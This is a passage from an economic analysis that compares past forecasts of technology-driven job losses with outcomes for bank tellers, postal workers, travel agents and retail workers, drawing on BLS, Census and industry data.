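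Bessen gives two reasons. First, cash machines made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Banks wanted a larger market share and could now afford to open more branches to get it, so the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Second, the job changed. Tellers spent less time on cash and more on what banks called relationship banking, which meant getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them loans and other services.

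It is worth doing the arithmetic on the branches:

change in tellers = change in tellers per branch × change in branches = (13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 = 0.93

On these figures alone, the number of urban tellers would have fallen by about 7 percent. Keeping it steady would have required 54 percent more branches, since 20 ÷ 13 is 1.54. The national count of tellers rose by 6 percent from 1988 to 2000, but it covers a different period and includes tellers outside cities, so the two results are compatible. Together, they suggest that new branches only roughly made up for the tellers each branch no longer needed. The popular claim that cash machines created teller jobs goes further than these figures support.

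It is also not certain why banks opened so many branches. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) adds that many states relaxed their limits on branches, both within and across state lines, in the 1980s and 1990s. If banks opened most of the new branches because of these legal changes, the timing was lucky for tellers. If they opened them because cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, the case is evidence of a demand response that might happen again with other technologies. Both probably mattered, but we can't observe what would have happened under the old laws.

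Finnish banks were already cutting jobs in the 1980s and 1990s, but the number of American tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to a peak of about 600,000 around 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*. By 2025 it had fallen roughly 40 percent, to 339,200. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its career guide page *Tellers*, attributes the decline to technology that reduces both the number of branches and the number of tellers in each. Branch numbers are falling because customers use online banking, including deposits by phone. Branches need fewer tellers because cash machines can do more and one teller can serve customers at several branches by video.

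Cash machines reduced the cost of a branch, but customers still had to visit a bank. With online banking, many of them no longer do, which makes a cheaper branch less useful to the bank. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, blames the smartphone in particular. The timing supports him. Online banking had been available on home computers since the 1990s, but the number of tellers stayed high for more than a decade afterward.

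Paper checks probably explain much of that delay. Customers could look up a balance or pay a bill on a home computer, but a check still had to get to the bank. Brookings credits a 2003 law, the Check 21 Act, with helping to make deposits by phone possible. The law let banks process an image of a check instead of the original, and customers could later take that image with a phone. Phone deposits finally reduced the number of tellers, but they were not the only cause, since the 2008 financial crisis and bank mergers also closed branches during these years.

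In BLS's 1999 projection, Braddock expected the number of tellers to fall 5.5 percent to 529,000 by 2008. Instead, it was still rising that year and reached about 600,000 in 2010, before a much larger decline. A 1995 forecast that online banking would eliminate a third of teller jobs by 2025 would have looked wrong for fifteen years, but would then have proved right about the direction, size and timing of the decline, and mostly right about its cause. Rifkin's forecast that tellers would virtually disappear remains wrong. BLS projects a further fall of 13 percent, to 294,500, by 2035.

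Even so, banks will need to fill about 26,800 teller positions a year, because so many tellers move to other jobs or retire. Banks can therefore reduce the number of tellers by the projected average of 4,500 a year largely through attrition.

### Postal work

Email threatened postal jobs by replacing letters, while office software threatened office jobs by replacing the work of typing and filing them. The claim that email would replace the mail is too vague to score strictly, but BLS's projections can be scored, and BLS expected postal employment to grow. For 1998 to 2008, Braddock projected 7.4 percent more mail carriers and 6.8 percent more postal clerks.

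BLS had twice underestimated growth in the number of mail carriers, which gave some reason for optimism. It projected growth of 3.3 percent for 1984–95, but the number rose by 37.9 percent. Alpert and Auyer found that it projected 8.8 percent for 1988–2000, but the number rose by 15.5 percent. That growth had stopped well before 2000, however. BLS counted 330,000 carriers in 1995 and 329,000 in 2000, while email was spreading to millions of homes.

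First-Class Mail, which includes most personal letters and bills, peaked in 2001 at a little over 100 billion pieces a year and has since fallen by more than half. The Postal Service's permanent workforce peaked at just under 800,000 in 1999 and has since shrunk by about a third, though the service now hires more temporary staff.

Postal jobs fell more slowly than letter volume because a carrier has to visit an address whether there are five letters for it or one, and the number of addresses grows every year. Online shopping has also given carriers more parcels, which take longer to deliver than letters. Sorting depends much more on the number of pieces, and machines had been taking over that work since before email. BLS eventually recognized the difference and projected that the number of sorters would fall about four times as fast as the number of carriers between 2010 and 2020.

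The forecast that email would replace letters was right that letter volume would fall and largely right that email would be the cause. It overstated the decline, since tens of billions of letters are still mailed each year, and it was early, because letter volume kept growing until 2001, several years after email became common. BLS projected in 1999 that postal jobs would increase, but the permanent workforce was then at its peak, so the projection had the direction wrong for the Postal Service as a whole. It may have been closer for carriers, because the workforce total also includes sorters, whose jobs were the most exposed to both email and machines.

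## Travel agents: forecasts and outcomes since 1995

Travel agents had less protection from the internet than mail carriers, who kept most of their jobs because somebody still has to visit every address. Much of a travel agent's work was looking up flights and fares on a screen that passengers couldn't see and then issuing a paper ticket. In the second half of the 1990s, the web let passengers look up flights and fares themselves, and electronic tickets let them fly without paper ones. The OECD expected travel agents to be among the hardest hit, and people who thought the web would remove middlemen could cite them as an example.

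The number of travel agent jobs in the United States fell by more than half, from 142,000 in 1996 to 61,500 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected growth, and still expected it as late as 2012. The web does not explain the whole decline, because airlines began cutting agents' pay before passengers could buy tickets on an airline's website.

### How agencies earned their money

For decades, airlines paid travel agencies commissions that passengers did not see. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Recommendations Concerning Travel Agents* (2005) explains that every airfare included a commission of 4 to 12 percent, so a ticket cost the same from an agency as from the airline. Airlines generally found that paying agencies cost less than keeping a large sales force of their own.

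By the early 1990s, airlines usually paid travel agencies a 10 percent commission, according to *The Travel Agency System Today*, a chapter in the 2002 report of the National Commission to Ensure Consumer Information and Choice. Congress had asked this panel to find out whether agents' finances were getting worse. Agencies deducted their commission from the ticket money and sent the rest to the airline through a clearing house. Airlines paid an additional "override" commission to agencies that met sales targets, but many small agencies never received one.

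The airline also paid the computer reservation system that the agent used, at about $4 per flight. A round trip with one connection each way had four flights, so booking it cost the airline about $16 on top of the commission. In 1999 airlines spent an average of $45.93 to sell a ticket through a traditional agency and $23.40 to sell one on their own websites, according to the General Accounting Office's *Airline Ticketing* (2003).

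### From 10 percent to nothing

In February 1995 Delta announced that it would pay no more than $50 in commission on a domestic ticket. Other airlines followed, and the cuts continued for seven years. The table shows the commission on a $600 domestic round trip, using the dates and rates in *The Travel Agency System Today*.

| Date | Change | Commission on a $600 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10 percent, no limit | $60 |
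| February 1995 | Limit of $50 | $50 |
| September 1997 | Rate cut to 8 percent | $48 |
| October 1999 | Rate cut to 5 percent | $30 |
| August 2001 | Limit cut to $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | No commission | $0 |

Agents did not steer passengers to airlines that paid higher commissions, though in theory they could have. The panel found that Delta lost no agency business by cutting commissions first. TWA went back to the old rates after settling an antitrust case, but its sales didn't rise, and several months later it brought back the limit on commissions. The other airlines could see that cutting commissions would not reduce their sales.

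Agencies replaced some of their lost income by charging customers directly. Fewer than 2.8 percent of agents charged a fee for issuing an airline ticket before 1995, and by 2002 the industry expected 95 percent of agencies to charge one on at least some tickets. A consultant to the panel found that customers accepted fees of up to $25 but feared that many leisure travelers would resist $40. Tickets had previously cost the same everywhere, but the fees meant that a passenger who bought directly from the airline paid less for the same seat.

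The panel described an industry "in distress" but didn't propose rescuing it. It attributed the distress to "economic forces that lie beyond the ability of regulation to control", according to TravelMole's *Report rules out help for US agents* (2002).

### How booking moved online

Airlines put flight information on their websites in 1995 and began taking bookings there a year later. The electronic ticket, also introduced in 1995, made online booking practical because airlines no longer had to mail paper tickets or hand them over at the airport. The online travel agencies Expedia and Travelocity at first built better booking sites than the airlines. In 2001 the five largest US airlines responded with their own online agency, Orbitz.

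The airlines then encouraged passengers to switch by offering bonus miles for booking online and fares that agents couldn't sell. Agents told the panel that customers often found web fares hundreds of dollars below the price on the agent's screen. Booking fees averaged almost $11 a ticket, too little to explain the gap, so the panel concluded that the airlines were using low fares to draw passengers away from agencies. It thought the airlines wanted control of their customers as much as lower costs, since an independent agent could always recommend a competitor.

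According to GAO, the share of tickets booked online rose from 7 to 30 percent between 1999 and 2002, and the share booked through traditional agencies fell from 67 to 46 percent. Airline call centers sold the rest, and their share barely changed. Low-cost airlines had moved further online. In the first half of 2002, JetBlue earned 63 percent of its revenue through its website and 10 percent through traditional agents.

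Business travelers mostly stayed with agencies. Their employers often required it, and less than 10 percent of corporate travel was booked online. The research firm PhoCusWright told the panel that traditional agencies' share of air sales for leisure trips and for business trips outside such corporate programs would fall from 49.6 percent in 2001 to 32.1 percent in 2004. This forecast can be checked because it gives a figure and a date, although it covers sales rather than jobs.

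### What BLS forecast

Bureau of Labor Statistics (1997) projected that travel agent jobs would grow 24.0 percent between 1996 and 2006, compared with 14.0 percent for all jobs. BLS published it two months after the airlines cut the commission rate to 8 percent. Two years later Braddock lowered the projected growth to 18.4 percent, still higher than for sales jobs in general. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2001) lowered it again, to 3.2 percent. Each time BLS revised its projection, it started from fewer agents than before and still projected that the number would rise.

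BLS then revised its forecast repeatedly. Edinformatics' *travel agent*, which reprints text from BLS's career handbook, forecasts a decline in employment for 2004–14. The next edition cited here, *Travel Agents*, forecasts 1 percent growth for 2006–16. BLS reasoned that demand for specialized services would "offset the service lost to Internet bookings for simpler itineraries". It expected more exotic and luxury trips, more travel by businesses and retiring baby boomers, and more foreign visitors who wanted tours.

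In 2012 the handbook's *Travel Agents* page projected growth of 10 percent for 2010–20, while saying that online booking would "continue to suppress demand". The most likely explanation is that part of the projected growth was recovery from the recession, since unemployment was high in 2010 and BLS assumes full employment in the target year.

Skift's *Travel Agent Employment Forecast in U.S. Shows Decline Over Next Decade* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reversed its forecast again, projecting a 12 percent fall for 2014–24. BLS then projected falls of 9 percent for 2016–26 and 26 percent for 2019–29. The latest edition of its *Travel Agents*, from August 2026, projects almost no change by 2035. BLS expects people to keep relying on agents for advice and for help when something goes wrong, but it also expects online resources, including AI tools, to limit demand by helping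 travelers plan and book their own trips.

| Projection | Jobs in first year | Forecast | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2006 | 142,000 | 176,000 (+24%) | 101,000 (−29%) | Wrong |
| 1998–2008 | 138,000 | 163,000 (+18%) | 101,000 in 2006, 82,800 in 2010 | Wrong |
| 2000–10 | 135,000 | 139,000 (+3%) | 82,800 (−39%) | Wrong |
| 2004–14 | 103,000 | Decline | 82,800 by 2010 | Right |
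| 2006–16 | 101,000 | 102,000 (+1%) | About 80,000 (−21%) | Wrong |
| 2010–20 | 82,800 | 91,100 (+10%) | About 80,000 in 2016, 61,500 in 2025 | Wrong |
| 2014–24 | – | −12% | 61,500 in 2025 | Right |
| 2016–26 | About 80,000 | −9% | 61,500 by 2025 (−23%) | Right |
| 2019–29 | – | −26% | Due in 2029 | – |
| 2025–35 | 61,500 | 61,700 (0%) | Due in 2035 | – |

The 2016 figure is an estimate. BLS's employer survey counted 68,680 travel agents that year but left out the self-employed, who made up 14 percent of all agents in 2010. If their share was the same in 2016, there were about 80,000 agents in total.

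The 1996–2006 projection was 74 percent too high and the 2000–10 projection was 68 percent too high. Both errors were large enough to mislead someone choosing a career, so they mattered by Rosenthal's rule. Errors in later projections were smaller, partly because BLS was then projecting changes of only about 10 percent up or down.

In its handbook, BLS predicted that online booking would take over simple trips and leave agents with the complicated ones, which is largely what happened. Margherio and colleagues had said much the same in 1998. But BLS also expected complicated trips to grow enough to make up for the lost simple ones, and they didn't.

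### Commission cuts, a recession or the web?

BLS's two series show similar timing for the job losses. In the projections series, which includes the self-employed, the number of agents fell 1.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2000, 6.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, 3.6 percent a year from 2004 to 2010 and 2.0 percent a year from 2010 to 2025. The first rate is the least reliable because the classification of occupations changed in 2000.

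The employer survey counted 124,030 travel agents in 2000 (*2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*) and 104,550 in 2002 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*), a fall of 8.2 percent a year. The decline slowed to 3.0 percent a year from 2002 to 2016.

Before 2000, most of the damage to travel agencies came from airlines cutting their commissions. Agencies' commission income peaked at $6.64 billion in 1997 and fell 28 percent to $4.8 billion by 2000, even though their ticket sales kept growing and reached a record $83.5 billion. On the whole, agencies hadn't lost their customers. The web can't have caused the first cut, because the airlines made it a year before they took bookings online.

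A recession then began in 2001, the September 11 attacks frightened passengers away, online booking grew quickly, and the airlines ended commissions altogether. Agencies' ticket sales fell by 16 percent in 2001 and their commission income by 25 percent. The average commission fell from about 5.7 to 5.2 percent of sales, so roughly three-fifths of the lost income came from lower sales and the rest from lower rates. By June 2002 there were 31 percent fewer agencies than at the 1994 peak.

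The recession and the attacks help to explain why so many jobs disappeared in those two or three years, but not why the jobs never came back. US airlines were carrying more passengers by the middle of the decade than in 2000, but the number of agents kept falling, from 103,000 in 2004 to 101,000 in 2006. The pattern was similar after the 2008 recession. The number of agents was 18 percent lower in 2010 than in 2006, and seems to have fallen slightly further by 2016, when the economy had recovered.

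That leaves the commission cuts and the web, which are hard to separate because each made the other more damaging to agencies. Without websites, nearly every agency would have charged a fee once the airlines ended commissions, and passengers who wanted to avoid it would have had to phone the airline. Ending commissions would also have been riskier for the airlines, because they would have needed agencies to reach most of their customers. When they ended base commissions in 2002, passengers were buying about 30 percent of tickets online, which must have made that last step much easier.

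If the airlines had built their websites without cutting commissions, agencies would have lost customers more slowly, because they could have sold tickets without charging a fee. But selling a ticket through a website cost an airline about half as much as selling it through an agency, so airlines would still have had a reason to offer lower fares online.

GAO found that the total sales of very large agencies, those selling more than $50 million of air travel a year, almost doubled after 1995, while those of agencies selling less than $2 million fell by 32 percent. It attributed much of the fall to leisure travelers booking online. The web is a more natural explanation than the commission cuts, which reduced what an agency earned on each ticket rather than the number of tickets it sold. Still, some small agencies may have closed because of the cuts, which would also have lowered the group's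 total sales. Small agencies got the least help from other payments. Each reservation system paid agencies an average of $233.4 million in incentives in 2002, up from $22.3 million in 1995, and most of that went to agencies with a high volume of bookings.

The pandemic, which stopped most travel in 2020, can explain only some of the more recent losses. The number of agents fell by about a quarter between 2016 and 2025, but about three-quarters of the jobs lost between 1996 and 2025 were gone by 2010.

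The web was probably the largest single cause of the decline, followed by the commission cuts. In 1999 the OECD expected travel agents to be hard hit. It was right about the direction and mostly right about the cause, though it gave no figure or date to test. Anyone who expected the occupation to disappear was wrong. Median pay for the remaining agents was 94 percent of the median for all workers in 2010 and 98 percent in 2025, which fits the idea that routine bookings moved to the web and agents kept the work that customers will pay for.

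### The agents BLS may have missed

The travel trade objects that official figures leave out independent contractors. Many agents now work from home, selling trips through a larger agency that shares the commission with them. BLS noted in its 2006–16 edition that technology was allowing a growing number of agents to do this.

The objection that official counts miss self-employed agents is correct for the employer survey but weaker for the projections series, because BLS adds the self-employed to that series from its household survey. The self-employed made up 14 percent of agents in 2004, 13 percent in 2006 and 12 percent in 2025, so the official figures show no shift toward self-employment. The household survey could still miss many of them, since a teacher who sells cruises at weekends would probably be counted as a teacher.

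BLS counted about 7,400 self-employed travel agents in 2025. If there were three times as many, the total number of agents would be about 76,000, still more than 40 percent below the 135,000 of 2000, even if BLS missed nobody in 2000. For the total to match 2000, BLS would have to be missing 73,500 agents, about ten times the number of self-employed agents it found. The early forecasts would also still be wrong. For the projection of 176,000 agents in 2006 to be right, BLS would have had to miss 75,000 people in a year when it found about 13,000 self-employed agents.

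The trade has a stronger case when changes in employment are small. In 2016 the total was only about 11,000 below the 91,100 that BLS had projected for 2020, and uncounted contractors could plausibly account for that gap. It is therefore uncertain whether employment fell between 2010 and 2016, though it clearly fell over the decades as a whole.

### Airline reservation clerks

If the web's main effect had been to remove middlemen, the airlines' own booking staff should have done well, since passengers were now dealing directly with the airlines. BLS's 2001 projections were consistent with that idea, showing employment of reservation and ticket agents growing by 14.5 percent between 2000 and 2010, from 191,000 to 219,000, more than four times as fast as that of travel agents. In 1999 Braddock had projected a rise of 6.0 percent over the decade to 2008.

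The number fell instead, to 165,000 in 2006, according to *Reservation and Transportation Ticket Agents and Travel Clerks*. About six in ten of these clerks worked for airlines and the rest for hotels, tour operators and other transport companies. Their number would have had to rise by a third in four years to reach 219,000 by 2010, but BLS now projected only 167,000 for 2016. It explained that passengers could check fares, buy tickets and check in online, and that airports and train stations had installed machines that did the same work.

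Airline clerks lost jobs for much the same reason as travel agents, even though they worked for the companies that were cutting the agents out. Passengers were now typing in their own bookings, just as customers were filling in the forms that data entry keyers and order clerks used to handle. The number of clerks fell more slowly, by 14 percent between 2000 and 2006, compared with 25 percent for travel agents. Airports still needed people to check passports, help passengers board and serve anyone the machines couldn't, and the airlines had no commission to take away from their own staff.

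## Shops and online selling: forecasts and outcomes since 1998

In 1998 Americans spent more online on travel than on anything else, and market researchers expected other kinds of shopping to move online too. They forecast how much people would buy online, while other writers forecast how many shop jobs would disappear as a result. People often treated the two forecasts as one, as though every dollar spent online removed a dollar's worth of work from a shop. They need to be judged separately, because online sales passed the highest forecast of the dot-com boom, nine years late, but the total number of retail jobs in the United States hardly changed.

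### How much people would buy online

Two research firms, Forrester Research and Jupiter Communications, produced the best-known forecasts, and their early ones were too low. According to *Online sales on the rise* (Richtmyer, 2000), Forrester predicted in 1997 that Americans would spend $7.2 billion online in 2000, but they had already spent about $18 billion by August of that year. A Forrester analyst said in the firm's defense that nobody in 1997 would have believed that computers would soon cost $500 and internet access would be free. Jupiter raised its forecast from $15.6 billion to $28 billion. Its director of forecasting attributed its low forecast to the marketing campaigns of companies such as America Online, which he thought had pushed people into shopping online sooner.

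Forrester's forecasts then rose quickly. In 1998 it expected online retail sales of $108 billion by 2003, or 6 percent of consumer retail spending, according to InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*. A year later, in *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*, it expected 49 million households to spend an average of $3,738 each. In 2000 it raised the figure again in *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales*, although a Forrester analyst acknowledged that online retailers had been "dropping like flies all year".

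The table compares these and some later forecasts with official figures, which are sums of the quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026).

| Forecast | Target year | Forecast sales | Census count for that year | Year the Census count passed the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 1997 | 2000 | $7.2 billion | $27.2 billion | By 2000 |
| Jupiter, 1997 | 2000 | $15.6 billion | $27.2 billion | By 2000 |
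| Forrester, 1998 | 2003 | $108 billion | $55.7 billion | 2006 |
| Forrester, 1999 | 2004 | $184 billion | $70.3 billion | 2011 |
| Jupiter, August 2000 | 2003 | $86.3 billion | $55.7 billion | 2005 |
| Forrester, August 2000 | 2003 | $143.8 billion | $55.7 billion | 2010 |
| Forrester, later in 2000 | 2005 | $269 billion | $88.8 billion | 2014 |
| Forrester, after the crash | 2008 | $229.9 billion | $138.1 billion | 2013 |
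| Forrester, mid-2010s | 2019 | $480 billion | $554.0 billion | 2018 |

The comparison is unfair to Forrester, which counted travel. The Census Bureau leaves out online travel services, ticket agencies and financial brokers because it doesn't class them as retailers (The Register, 2004). Forrester's count for 2003 was $95.7 billion. By that count, its 1998 forecast was 13 percent too high, a good result for a market that had grown twelvefold in five years.

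The forecast share of 6 percent also depended on the definition of retail spending. If $108 billion was 6 percent, the implied total was $1.8 trillion, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2003 Highlights* puts all retail sales in 2003 at almost $3.3 trillion. Even if Forrester's dollar figure had been right, online sales would have been 3.3 percent of the Census total. They were 1.7 percent, and they first reached 6 percent at the end of 2013.

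Growth rates are a better test, because a difference in definition affects the first and last years alike. In late 2000 Forrester expected online sales to grow from $44.8 billion that year to $269 billion in 2005, or 43 percent a year. Sales in the Census series grew by 27 percent a year, so the forecasts of 1999 and 2000 were much too high on any definition. Forrester reasoned that more shoppers would attract more retailers, who would attract more shoppers. That did happen, but it had also depended on cheap money from investors, which was running out by the summer of 2000. Jupiter's forecaster warned at the time that growth could slow for this reason, and his forecast for 2003 was much closer to actual sales than Forrester's.

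Forrester's forecast after the crash was 66 percent above the Census count for 2008, as the table shows, but it was close on growth. Forrester expected online sales to grow 19 percent a year from 2003, and the Census figures grew 20 percent a year, even though 2008 was a recession year. Forrester also expected online sales to reach 10 percent of all retail sales by 2008, which did not happen until early 2019 on the Census measure.

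By the 2010s the errors had changed direction again. APMdigest's *US Online Retail Sales to Top $480 Billion by 2019, Says Forrester* reports a forecast that was about $74 billion too low even before the pandemic began.

Even a skeptical forecast of online grocery sales from the late 1990s was probably too high. A Forrester analyst who complained about "a lot of hype" predicted that online groceries would remain a tiny market, with sales of $10.8 billion in 2003, according to InternetNews' *Online Grocery Sales $10.8 Billion in 2003*. Forrester later counted $3.7 billion of online food and drink sales for that year, though the categories may not match exactly because the forecast seems to have covered household goods too.

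The online share of U.S. retail sales rose from 0.6 percent at the end of 1999 to 11.9 percent at the start of 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). It jumped to 16.3 percent in the first months of the pandemic, fell to 14.2 percent by the spring of 2022 as people returned to shops, and then rose slowly again. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 17.2 percent before seasonal adjustment, so shops still took more than four-fifths of sales. Seasonally adjusted online sales in that quarter were $347.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026), which is more than Forrester expected Americans to spend online in all of 2005.

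### What this was supposed to do to shop jobs

Predictions about jobs were vaguer. Rifkin had listed salesclerks among the occupations close to extinction, and the OECD expected retail to be among the hardest-hit sectors. As late as 2013 the investor Marc Andreessen, who had helped create one of the first popular web browsers, predicted that online sellers would put ordinary retailers out of business, but like Rifkin and the OECD he gave no date.

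Forrester had more reason than most to promote the web, but it didn't expect shops to vanish. In 1999 it thought the winners would be well-known retailers that added websites to strong store networks. In 2000 it expected the web to influence $378 billion of purchases in shops in 2005, more than it expected people to spend online. Its guess about the winners was sensible for the industry, though Amazon is the great exception.

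Braddock projected for BLS that marketing and sales jobs would grow by 14.9 percent between 1998 and 2008, from 15.3 million to 17.6 million, after growing by 23.8 percent in the previous decade. He attributed part of the slowdown to automated sales systems, which let shops sell the same amount with fewer staff. He projected that the number of retail salespersons would rise by 13.9 percent to 4.62 million by 2008, and the number of cashiers by 17.4 percent to 3.75 million.

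BLS later put the 2008 totals at about 4.5 million salespersons and a little under 3.6 million cashiers. Both projections got the direction right and came within about 6 percent of these totals, although changes in the occupation categories make the comparison approximate. The projections would have been a good guide for someone considering shop work in 1998, and a far better one than Rifkin's forecast.

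The longest consistent count of jobs in U.S. retailing as a whole is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Retail Trade* (2026), which includes the self-employed. It shows 16.5 million jobs in 2000, a peak of 16.6 million in 2016 and 16.1 million in 2025, 2.4 percent fewer than in 2000. In the payroll survey, which covers only employees, the number of retail jobs has barely changed in recent months and was 15.48 million in November 2026.

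If shop jobs had fallen in proportion to the share of sales that went online, retailing would have lost about 2.8 million of its 16.5 million jobs. It lost 400,000, mainly because total spending grew. Shops sold about $3.2 trillion of goods in 2003, and in the second quarter of 2026 they were selling at a rate of about $6.6 trillion a year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). Inflation accounts for most of the increase, but shops clearly did not have 17 percent less to do. Online sales also include orders that store staff pick from their own shelves, because the Census Bureau counts any sale ordered online as an online sale. In 2003 car and parts dealers made 17 percent of online retail sales, and a dealership still had to complete the sale and hand over the car.

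Retail employment held steady between 2000 and 2024, while private employment as a whole grew by 20.5 percent. If retail had kept pace, it would have had about 19.9 million jobs in 2024 instead of 16.3 million. Online selling probably explains some of that gap of 3.6 million, but large chains were also learning to sell more with fewer people, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

The biggest fall in retail jobs had little to do with the web. Retailing lost 1.3 million jobs between 2007 and 2010, while the online share of sales rose only from about 3.5 to 4.6 percent. The recession was the obvious cause, and the jobs had come back by 2016.

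### The trades that shrank most

Some kinds of shop did collapse. The table gives the years with comparable counts. The video rental figures come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industries with employment decreases from 2000 to 2024* (2025) and cover employees only.

| Trade | Jobs at or near the peak | Latest count | Change | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video rental | 163,500 (2000) | 2,700 (2024) | −98% | 15.7% |
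| Bookshops and news dealers | 187,000 (2000) | 60,400 (2025) | −68% | 4.4% |
| Department stores | 1,752,500 (2001) | 927,900 (2025) | −47% | 2.6% |
| All retail | 16,617,300 (2016) | 16,114,100 (2025) | −3% | 0.3% |

Video rental had the steepest fall of any industry on the BLS list, worse even than one-hour photo developing. Employment peaked in 1999 and was only 15 percent lower in 2005, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Real Estate and Rental and Leasing* (2026). Over the next ten years, 91 percent of the remaining jobs disappeared. Netflix had been mailing DVDs to customers who ordered online since the late 1990s, and it began streaming in 2007. Supermarket rental kiosks, which had nothing to do with the web, also took some of the trade. But the kiosks later lost out to streaming too, so it is fair to attribute the job losses to the internet.

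U.S. bookshop employment rose by 22 percent in the five years after Amazon opened in 1995, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Chains such as Borders and Barnes & Noble were opening very large stores in those years. In 2003 online and mail-order companies took 52 percent of their book and magazine orders over the internet, the highest share for any type of goods. Yet bookshops lost only 13 percent of their jobs between 2000 and 2008, then 40 percent in the next five years.

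In those five years, the recession cut spending, Amazon's Kindle made e-books popular, and Borders went out of business in 2011. Much of the decline was due to the web, since both online bookselling and e-books depend on it, but the recession probably determined the timing. The count also includes newsstands, which lost business as sales of printed newspapers and magazines fell.

The industry profile *NAICS 451220* lists 64,077 employees in 7,588 record shops in 1991. In 2012 the official classification merged record shops with electronics stores, so there is no comparable recent count. The merger suggests that few record shops remained, but it doesn't show how many.

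Department stores lost far more jobs than the other trades, and online selling is a weaker explanation for their losses. Their employment began to fall after 2001, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. Online sales were 1.1 percent of retail in 2001 and still only about 3 percent in 2006, by which time department stores had lost 12 percent of their jobs. Big-box chains are a likelier cause in those years, when Walmart and its rivals were opening supercenters, which sell both groceries and general goods.

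Some of these jobs were reclassified rather than lost. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts a discount store such as an ordinary Walmart as a department store, but when the company enlarges it into a supercenter, its staff move to another category. General merchandise stores of all kinds employed 3.25 million people in April 2026, according to the BLS's *All Employees, General Merchandise Retailers* (2026). Department stores accounted for less than a third of those jobs. The case that the web caused job losses is stronger after 2011. Department stores lost 30 percent of their jobs between 2011 and 2019, while the economy grew steadily and the online share of sales doubled.

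Department stores and bookshops together had about 940,000 fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2000. Retailing as a whole lost only 400,000, so the rest of the industry must have gained about 540,000.

### The "retail apocalypse" and the missing salespeople

In 2017 a run of bankruptcies and store closures, Toys "R" Us among them, led journalists to write of a "retail apocalypse". Credit Suisse analysts forecast that year that 20 to 25 percent of American malls would close within five years. The forecast is hard to score exactly because mall counts vary with the definition of a mall. The analysts were right to worry about malls, since department stores, which anchor most of them, lost 19 percent of their jobs between 2017 and 2022. Retailing as a whole lost 2.4 percent over the same period, which includes the pandemic.

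Another bank, UBS, estimated in 2019 that 75,000 more stores would have to close by 2026 if the online share of sales rose from 16 to 25 percent. UBS defined retail more narrowly than the Census Bureau, which put the online share at 10.3 percent in the spring of 2019 and 17.1 percent in the spring of 2026, a slightly bigger proportional increase than UBS had assumed. Yet retail employment in 2025 was only 1.3 percent lower than in 2019. Employment figures don't measure store closures, because new stores open and some chains closed stores while hiring for the ones they kept. But people who read the estimate as a forecast of mass job loss were mistaken.

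Retail sales was one occupation that did shrink as the headlines implied, from about 4.6 million salespersons in 2014 to about 3.7 million in 2023, according to BLS's employer survey. BLS had projected stable employment, which Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, calls a major miss. He adds that Census data showed an earlier decline, which he suggests BLS's survey may have missed because of how it handles small businesses and people with more than one job.

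Total retail employment was slightly higher in 2023 than in 2014, so stores must have hired other kinds of workers in place of salespeople. Part of the change comes from how jobs are classified. Since 2018 there has been a separate occupation called "stockers and order fillers", which includes people who collect online orders from supermarket shelves, even if they used to serve customers.

Self-checkout is another possible cause, but it should have reduced cashier jobs first, and the number of cashiers fell only from about 3.4 million to 3.3 million over the same nine years. Salespeople mostly sell clothes, electronics and furniture, which people readily buy online, whereas many cashiers work in supermarkets, where most customers still shop in person. The pattern therefore fits online selling better than self-checkout. Self-checkout may still have limited the number of cashiers, since shops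 handled more sales in 2023 without adding any.

### Do warehouse jobs make up for shop jobs?

Online shopping turns some of the customer's unpaid work into paid work. In a shop, customers find the goods and carry them home themselves. When they order online, a warehouse worker finds the goods and a driver delivers them. Online travel booking had the opposite effect, because travelers took over work that agents used to do.

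Michael Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *How Ecommerce Creates Jobs and Reduces Income Inequality* (2017) that job gains from e-commerce outweighed the losses. Using national job counts, he estimated that online retailers and fulfillment centers (the warehouses that pack online orders) gained about 400,000 jobs between late 2007 and mid-2017, while shops lost about 140,000. He also estimated that fulfillment centers paid about 31 percent more than shops in the same area.

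The BLS retail series, which includes online retailers, is consistent with the first of these estimates. Its total was 16.61 million in both 2007 and 2017. But Mandel's method must assume that warehousing growth comes from online selling, when some of it comes from manufacturers and store chains outsourcing their storage to specialist firms. National totals also leave out what happened to people who lost shop jobs, who may live far from the nearest fulfillment center.

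In *Creative Destruction? Impact of E-Commerce on the Retail Sector* (2022), Sudheer Chava, Alexander Oettl, Manpreet Singh and Linghang Zeng studied retail workers using payroll records for about 2.6 million of them and the opening dates of a large online retailer's fulfillment centers. Because the centers opened in different places at different times, the economists could compare workers in counties where one had just opened with similar workers elsewhere. After a center opened, the income of nearby retail workers fell by 2.4 percent relative to the others. Hourly staff bore most of the loss, mainly because they worked fewer hours. Shops near the centers also sold less and employed fewer people.

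Unlike national totals, the comparison removes the effect of anything that hits the whole country at once, such as a recession. But the company chose where to build. If it picked places where online orders were already growing fast, shops there would have suffered even without the center, and the study would overstate the harm the center did. The study also understates the total harm from online selling, because people in the comparison counties shop online too, and it measures only the extra harm from having a center nearby.

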